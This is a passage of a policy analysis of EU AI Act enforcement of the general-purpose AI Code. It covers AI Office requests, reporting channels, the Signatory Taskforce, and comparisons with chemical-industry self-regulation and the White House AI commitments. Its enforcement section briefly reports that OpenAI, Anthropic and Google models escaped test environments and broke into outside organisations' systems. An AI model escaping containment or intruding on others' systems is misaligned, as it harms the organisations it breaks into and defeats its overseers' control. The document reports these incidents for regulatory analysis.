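The Omnibus removed the general-validity power, which the Commission might have used to bind companies that refused to sign the code. For a company like Meta, this removal may matter more than a few months' delay. CCIA Europe's June paper did not ask for the power to be removed.

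The paper called for the AI Office to become the central enforcer of transparency rules for low-risk applications, and this has partly happened. The AI Office enforces those rules for AI systems from the same provider as the underlying model, and for systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities enforce them for most other systems. The largest members of CCIA Europe, which build products on their own models, benefit most from this.

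### The first months of enforcement

Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office could ask companies for access to their models but could not require it. In spring 2026, it wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its new models. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it, according to IAPP.

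In July, shortly before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies two days before it could compel them to answer.

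The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. His firm represents providers, so he is in a position to know, but he also has a reason to stress how demanding the new phase is. The AI Office expected companies to have checked whether the rules applied to them, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

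*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request. The Commission's September list had 22 signatories, including xAI. Unless that list was badly out of date, at least nine of the recipients had not signed the Code, so refusing to sign did not exempt a company from the AI Office's scrutiny.

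Some providers received no request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers. That is consistent with what the Commission promised signatories, but it also means that a company on good terms with the AI Office can avoid a formal request that would leave a record.

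On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked both companies for information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Its requests covered, among other subjects, outside evaluation, the duty that technology associations had tried hardest to remove from the Code.

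By early December 2026 there was no public record of a fine, a recall or a formal finding that a GPAI provider had broken the Act. Four months is not long for a case of this kind. The Commission took about two years to fine X after opening its case under the Digital Services Act. The absence of a fine so far is weak evidence about whether companies comply or whether the AI Office is willing to punish them.

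### Whether the law covers tests that go wrong

The summer's incidents exposed a possible gap in the AI Act, which generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's models escaped from a test, so the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply to what they did. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that, after Google disclosed a similar incident with a Gemini model, legal experts were asking how far the AI Office's powers extend.

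However, there is a good argument that the exemption does not cover everything before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. Including "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also excludes tests in real-world conditions, although it is debatable whether a test in a closed environment becomes a real-world test when the model escapes into someone else's systems.

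The answer affects how much of the Code the AI Office can enforce. Under the third draft, signatories would start assessing risks while still developing a model. If the exemption prevails, a signatory could break a promise about development without breaking any law, as long as it had not yet put the model on the EU market. The Commission could raise the matter in a dialogue but would have trouble fining the company. A technology association defending a reading of Article 55 has more to gain from this dispute than from rewording another clause of the Code.

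### Staff and pace

Agence Europe, citing an answer by Virkkunen, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit responsible at 36 people in late July. Either figure is little more than one official per company that received a request in August. These officials also have to run the compliance dialogues, read safety reports and evaluate models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was expanding the office that summer.

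The shortage makes the Code's wording more important. An official can check whether a company met a deadline in a few minutes, but a specialist may need weeks to judge whether its safeguards are appropriate. If the AI Office has too few specialists, the vaguer parts of the Safety and Security chapter may go unexamined unless something goes wrong. The Office has some outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert it to systemic risks, and from its appointed lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

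Politicians who support the Act have criticised the results. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, told a podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his remark alongside a New York Times investigation which found that tight budgets and worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act down. Both lawmakers spoke before the AI Office could have finished a case, so their criticism is better evidence of how ready the office was than of how well it judges cases.

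### Who can report a breach

In August 2026 the AI Office opened three reporting channels, and they don't all cover general-purpose models.

| Channel | Who can use it | Whom the report can be about |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider | Providers of AI systems or GPAI models |
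| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on GPAI models | Providers of those models |

The public can therefore complain about a chatbot but has no dedicated channel for complaints about the model behind it. For example, a federation of publishers might think a developer has ignored its members' opt-outs, but it is not a downstream provider and probably has no whistleblower. It can complain to the developer under the Copyright chapter or write to the AI Office, which may not reply.

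Associations of downstream companies are better placed to enforce the code. Article 89 of the AI Act gives these companies the right to complain that a model provider has broken the Act, but they have to set out the facts and the provisions concerned. A small company may not have the lawyers for this, and it may be afraid of annoying a supplier it depends on. DigitalEurope or a national association could collect evidence from several members and help one of them file a complaint. It would have to do this even when the supplier is also a member and pays higher fees than the company complaining.

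The AI Office treats the reports as confidential. This protects whistleblowers, who may lose their jobs, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how many complaints have come in and how many led to action. The Irish advertising body publishes those figures for the complaints it receives. The AI Office could do the same without naming anyone.

### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office and the companies that signed the Code will work out much of what it means in practice through discussion. The Signatory Taskforce, which has met since 30 January 2026, was set up for this. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes its rules. The AI Office calls meetings at least once a year, on its own initiative or when members ask. Signatories choose whether to join, and most have. Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research and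 may comment on the AI Office's guidance. The guidance still goes through the usual public consultations, so members can comment twice.

At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, companies and the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in safety frameworks. Such a clause lets a company change its approach to safety if a competitor has already released a model that may be unsafe, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little danger. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office insisted companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A generous reading of "exceptional" would weaken the chapter considerably, and comparing drafts of the Code would not reveal this because the text would be the same.

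The meeting also mattered to rightsholders, because the AI Office went over the measure on web crawlers, which requires signatories to publish how they respect opt-outs. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* adds that companies are expected to let affected rightsholders receive automatic notifications when that information changes. Publishers' associations would presumably have had a lot to say about how well this works, but they are not members of the taskforce.

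The Taskforce does some of an industry association's work inside the regulator. It brings competitors together, helps them agree on how to read the rules and gives officials one place to hear from the industry. Google and Microsoft can raise problems there directly, so they have less need for CCIA Europe to do it for them. But the Taskforce has no staff to write position papers, its members don't have to agree on anything, and the AI Office runs the meetings. Companies also speak in front of the authority that may fine them, which should discourage them from proposing more ambitious interpretations of the rules.

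Industry associations can't join the Taskforce, because only GPAI providers sign the Code. Meta has no seat either, so it has given up some influence over how the AI Office interprets a text the Office may still use as a benchmark. The Taskforce may gather views from third parties, including associations and civil society groups, but being consulted is a much weaker position than membership. CCIA Europe can at least ask its members what happened in the Taskforce, which a civil society group usually can't do.

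The AI Office publishes the Taskforce's rules and membership, registers its meetings and issues high-level summaries, all subject to commercial confidentiality. CADE's accounts of the July meeting give the AI Office's position on marginal-risk clauses but not the position of any company. Outsiders had the same trouble learning companies' positions in the provider workshops during the drafting. Publishing members' written comments on the guidance would help here too.

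Outsiders have had more of a say in what makes an evaluator qualified and independent. The AI Office held a workshop on this question and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has since invited experts to another workshop, on how to evaluate models with systemic risk. A loose definition of an independent evaluator would let a provider hire a sympathetic one. Technology associations failed to get outside evaluation removed from the Code, but they can still try to influence who qualifies as an evaluator.

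## Judging who signs and who complies

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short to show whether signatories keep the promises in the GPAI Code. The chemical industry has a much longer record. Its associations have run a code called Responsible Care since 1989, and American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners take part. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members, which is rarely possible for an association's code.

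### What chemical companies promised

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care to improve the industry's reputation. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

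Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing" reductions in waste without giving a figure, so a company could in principle satisfy it by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

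The association increased the pressure over time. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, its board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for putting all the practices into effect and gave a committee the names of companies that were behind. In June 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send them the ranking. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, which would improve the association's average without helping the people who live near those companies' factories.

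### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Around a third of the facilities belonged to members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and considered a facility dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted.

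Large, well-known companies and those that mainly made chemicals had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and they joined more often. So did companies that polluted more than others in their sector, and companies in the most polluting sectors.

Once in the programme, members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for everything about a company that stays the same over time. With this control, however, an effect can be detected only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

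The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members sped up their reductions while members continued at about their old pace, yet an association could easily present the overall fall as its own achievement. King and Lenox suggest, as one interpretation, that the programme may have turned campaigners' attention to the companies outside it.

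Later research tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join. One approach used companies' membership of the association before Responsible Care existed, because they can't have joined then to hide behind the programme. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, taking part raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

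By contrast, Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents. Among 2,963 plants over the same years, it prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave an estimate of 0.66, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Companies may have followed the parts of the code that served their own interests, since an explosion destroys the owner's property and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

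For AI, this suggests that a code's record on one kind of harm is a poor guide to its record on another. A provider has much stronger reasons of its own to stop thieves from copying its model than to look for harms to people who will never be its customers.

### Why poor performers join

King and Lenox found a pattern that economists call adverse selection. A code attracts the wrong members when outsiders reward membership but can't see who follows the rules. After an accident, for example, a company can point to its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent, and this protection is most valuable to the companies most likely to need it.

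Suppose membership is worth €3 million to a clean company and €5 million to a dirty one. Following the code would cost the dirty company €8 million but the clean company only €1 million, because it already does most of what the code requires.

| | Clean company | Dirty company |
|---|---|---|
| Association checks and expels | Gains €2 million by joining | Would lose €3 million, so stays out |
| Nobody checks | Gains at least €2 million by joining | Joins, ignores the code and gains €5 million |

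Once customers notice who else belongs, membership may be worth less than €1 million to the clean company, which then has no reason to stay and follow the code. King and Lenox saw no sign that this had happened among chemical companies. The mix of members was fairly stable, perhaps because the largest companies depended so much on the industry's reputation that they tolerated the others.

Moral hazard is a related problem. Membership protects companies from criticism, so they can make less effort once they join. The evidence for this in Responsible Care is weaker than that for adverse selection, because it depends on members having improved more slowly than non-members, not just at the same rate.

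Whether a programme expels members that break its rules may determine which companies join. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises research by Lenox and Jennifer Nash on four association programmes and more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. In at least one programme the dirtier companies tended to join, while in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the less successful ones had not.

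Lenox presents this explanation as speculation, and four programmes are too few to settle it. Customers may also affect who joins and who complies. Nash describes a textile programme that was optional for the association's members, and about a third took part. The participants tended to supply clothing brands such as Levi's, which had codes of their own. A supplier whose customers ask about pollution has a reason to join and to pollute less, whatever the association does to offenders.

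### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care had let companies assess their own compliance. In 2005, it made certification by an outside body compulsory, but this seems to have made little difference.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared participants with other chemical plants before and after third-party certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Certification could still have had a small effect that was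 lost in such variable data, but anyone who claims that it solved the problem has to explain why neither study detected an effect.

The certifiers' criteria may be part of the answer. Before certification became compulsory, the association offered a voluntary version. Nash explains that it checked whether a company had, for instance, a documented plan for responding to a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. If the later certification was similar, a company could earn a certificate with good paperwork, without changing its equipment.

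Andrew King still regards impartial checking as a mark of successful programmes. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he adds that they also rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. This is consistent with the disappointing results on certification, because a check can change behaviour only if it covers the right thing and someone acts on a bad result.

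The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so readers cannot tell whether 6% is better or worse than what would have happened anyway. Several of its other figures, including a 14% fall for greenhouse gases, measure intensity, or emissions relative to output. A company that grows quickly can reduce its intensity while emitting more in total.

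### The White House commitments

The AI industry's closest equivalent to these studies concerns voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment, and the White House set up no procedure for checking compliance.

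*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30. Apple came last with four, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

These scores are based on public evidence of compliance. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it got no points for security, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some scores are too generous. Anthropic, Cohere and IBM got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because their main models didn't produce any. The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and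 agreed on 76% before discussing the rest.

The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that without a White House commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to find out whether it led them to do anything differently.

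Companies sometimes judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17%, while its detailed results give 23%. The averages differ because the introduction lists Palantir among the companies with no points, while the table gives it all three points. Both averages are low, but companies also have a better excuse for saying little about this commitment than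 about any other.

### Three explanations for the Forum's lead

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 took the top six places. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the forum, and Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024. Across all indicators, the six members scored 134 out of 180 points (74.4%), while the other ten companies scored 122 out of 300 (40.7%). This seems to be the opposite of Responsible Care, where the association attracted the poor performers.

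Members got some credit for being members, but this explains little of the gap. Three indicators concern sharing information with other companies or joining a forum for doing so, and Wang and colleagues cite Forum membership as the reason for awarding points on at least two of them. Without these three indicators, the members' average falls to 116 out of 162 (71.6%) and the others' to 108 out of 270 (40.0%), so the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to 32.

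Removing the four indicators on labelling audio and images, which many companies passed by default, widens the gap. Without all seven doubtful indicators, members average 67% and the others 32%. The scoring therefore explains very little of the members' lead.

The Forum may have helped its members to do better. It publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies carry out voluntary commitments, and it gives their staff a place to compare methods. If this mattered a great deal, members should be furthest ahead on the safety work that the Forum deals with. The averages for each commitment, calculated from the same indicators, offer a rough test:

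| Commitment | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Adversarial testing | 67% | 17% |
| Information sharing | 83% | 35% |
| Security of model weights | 44% | 10% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Labelling of AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 88% |

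Forum members are furthest ahead on finding flaws and testing, but they are also well ahead on society's greatest challenges, which include climate research and worker training. The Forum has little to do with those, so its members' lead there probably reflects their money and staff.

That supports the remaining explanation, that better-prepared companies joined. The four founders set up the Forum in the same month they made their White House commitments, and they already trained some of the most capable models in the world. Some of the ten other companies hardly developed models at all. As Wang and colleagues point out, it makes little sense to ask those companies how they protect their model weights. They are also a poor comparison group for OpenAI.

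Inflection is a slightly better comparison. It was the only one of the seven original signatories that stayed out of the Forum, and it scored 37%, far below the other six. The Forum's founders also scored higher than the two companies that joined in May 2024, with 78% against 67%. These gaps could equally mean that the Forum helps companies comply or that the companies keenest to comply founded it, while less keen ones joined later or not at all.

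To tell whether joining the Forum made companies disclose more, researchers would need scores from before July 2023. They could then check whether Amazon and Meta improved faster after joining than companies outside it, such as IBM and Nvidia, did over the same months. King and Lenox could make this kind of comparison because the government had been collecting emissions data since 1987, but nobody had scored the AI companies in the same way beforehand. For now, the Forum's lead is good evidence that its members disclosed more, but only weak evidence that the Forum is the reason.

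### Who signed the GPAI Code

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole GPAI Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The 21 include most of the best-known American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least eight are European, including Mistral AI and Pleias from France, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany, and Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb from Italy.

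Meta is the most prominent absence, and none of the leading Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is on the list either.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of uptake unless we also know how many companies the Code is for. The AI Office sent its August requests for information to more than 30 companies, which suggests that a substantial minority of providers have not signed. A small company that will never train a model with systemic risk also counts the same as Google. For most of the 21 signatories, the Safety and Security chapter imposes no duties at present. Uptake of that chapter depends on a handful of companies, so xAI's signature on it matters more than a dozen of the others.

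The companies that signed the GPAI Code can be compared with those that made commitments to the White House. Seven of the 16 appear on the Commission's list. The table gives their average scores from Wang and colleagues' indicators, grouped by Forum membership at the end of 2024:

| | Signed the whole GPAI Code | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 76% (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI) | 67% (Meta) |
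| Other companies | 48% (Cohere, IBM) | 39% (Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI) |

Overall, the seven signatories averaged 68% and the other nine companies 42%. Within each row, too, the companies that signed had scored higher. If the Code had the same problem as Responsible Care in its early years, the weakest performers should have been especially likely to sign, but these scores don't show that pattern. The groups are very small, though, and some of the companies in the bottom right may have had no reason to sign because they may not provide a general-purpose model in the EU.

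Adverse selection may also become a problem later. Signatories can expect fewer requests for information than other providers, and a company with something to hide would value that highly. It could get this benefit without complying if the AI Office rarely checks whether signatories do what their documents say, and with so few staff the Office may not check often.

### Refusals and partial signatures

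Meta does not object to voluntary commitments as such. It made the White House commitments in 2023. In May 2024, it joined 15 other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments secured at a summit in Seoul. Wang and colleagues list all 16 companies. Eight of them have since signed the whole GPAI Code, and xAI has signed one chapter. The other seven are G42, Inflection, Meta, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

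Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, so at least one Chinese developer was willing to make public safety promises that no regulator enforced. The GPAI Code differs from those commitments in that it is backed by a law with fines, is far more detailed, and has a chapter on copyright. Any of these differences could have deterred Meta or Zhipu from signing the Code, and their absence from the list of signatories doesn't alone show which one did.

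xAI's choice reveals a bit more. By signing only the Safety and Security chapter, it accepted the part with the heaviest duties and the outside evaluators, and turned down the parts on transparency and copyright. For this company, at least, the safety measures were evidently not the obstacle. The chapters were separate documents, so the drafters got a signature on one that they might otherwise have lost altogether. The same design lets a company choose the chapter that suits it and still appear on the Commission's page.

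Some companies had access to the drafters but did not sign. Of the eight AI or software companies in Alexander Peukert's log of meetings on copyright, three are on the list of signatories (Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI) and five are not (Adobe, Alibaba, Hugging Face, Meta and Midjourney). Drafters who make a concession to win a company's signature therefore take a risk, because they can't take the concession back if the company doesn't sign.

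### Signing a code that one's association attacks

An industry association's criticism of a code doesn't necessarily mean its members will refuse to sign it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all on a 2021 list of CCIA's members. Three of the four signed the final Code shortly after CCIA Europe criticized it, though they may no longer have been members by 2025.

A company can sign a code and criticize it through an industry association without contradicting itself. It may think the code is too strict and still prefer signing it to proving its compliance some other way. It also loses very little by criticizing the code through an association, and the criticism might lead to a less strict version at the next review.

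In December 2024, CCIA Europe warned that developers might not adhere to the Code. It was right about Meta and wrong about the other three, so an official who took the warning as a forecast for all its members would have overestimated the risk that they would refuse. Individual companies' statements were better evidence, but still mixed, since Meta and Google both threatened not to sign and only Meta followed through.

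Forum membership predicted signatures better. Five of the six companies that were members at the end of 2024 signed the whole Code. This is unsurprising, since the Forum's members had chosen to work together on safety and had already written down much of what the Safety and Security chapter requires. There is no public evidence that the Forum encouraged anyone to sign.

No association has a documented role in getting companies to sign the GPAI Code. Under the 2018 disinformation code, associations promised to encourage their members to join. This time the Commission dealt with providers directly, so nobody asked associations for such a promise. An association of smaller developers could still help by publishing a plain guide to the Transparency and Copyright chapters. Many of its members may not know whether the duties apply to them, and a guide would probably persuade more of them to sign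 than another letter about simplification.

### Why a company might sign

The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other companies will have. Their value depends on the company. A small developer saves the cost of designing its own way to prove compliance, because the Model Documentation Form provides much of what it needs. A very large developer can afford to design its own method, but it has more to lose from a dispute over whether that method is adequate.

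Signing also gives a company a seat in the Signatory Taskforce, where it can influence how the AI Office interprets the code. It also pleases business customers, who rely on the provider's documentation for their own compliance. King and Lenox found that visible companies whose business depended on chemicals were the most likely to join Responsible Care. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so an accident at a competitor could hurt them badly. Meta earns its money from advertising and can worry less about the reputation of AI developers.

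That last comparison has limits, because Google also earns most of its revenue from advertising, and it signed. Motives are hard to establish from the outside, since a company will naturally cite responsibility in its announcement and leave out the lighter paperwork. They also matter less than whether anyone can tell if a provider keeps its commitments, which it has to do even if it signed purely to save on legal fees.

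### How outsiders could measure compliance

To study the GPAI Code's effect, researchers need the same measurement for signatories and non-signatories, from before and after the summer of 2025. They can't use most of the Code's paperwork for this comparison, because signatories send it to the AI Office and publish little of it.

Reports of serious incidents look more promising, because the law requires them from non-signatories too. The AI Office could publish yearly totals for signatories and non-signatories, but there are so few large non-signatories that readers could guess which figures were Meta's. The totals could also mislead, since a company that looks hard for incidents will report more of them. Similarly, Responsible Care's members may have appeared to pollute more because they kept better records.

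Researchers could also repeat the White House exercise every year, scoring the same companies on the same 30 indicators, to see whether signatories of the GPAI Code pull further ahead of the others. The scores would still measure disclosure and would cover the Code's commitments only roughly, but researchers wouldn't need anyone's permission to produce them. Companies could make the scoring easier by listing each of their commitments next to what they have done about it, as Anthropic does on a web page that Wang and colleagues praise.

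Website server records may be AI's closest equivalent to the chemical industry's emissions data. They can show whose crawlers ignore robots.txt, whether or not the companies have signed the code. A federation of publishers is well placed to collect existing records from thousands of its members' sites for the years before and after August 2025. It could then compare Google's and OpenAI's crawlers with Meta's. The results would miss the worst behaviour because some crawlers disguise themselves, and technology companies would want an independent researcher to do the counting.
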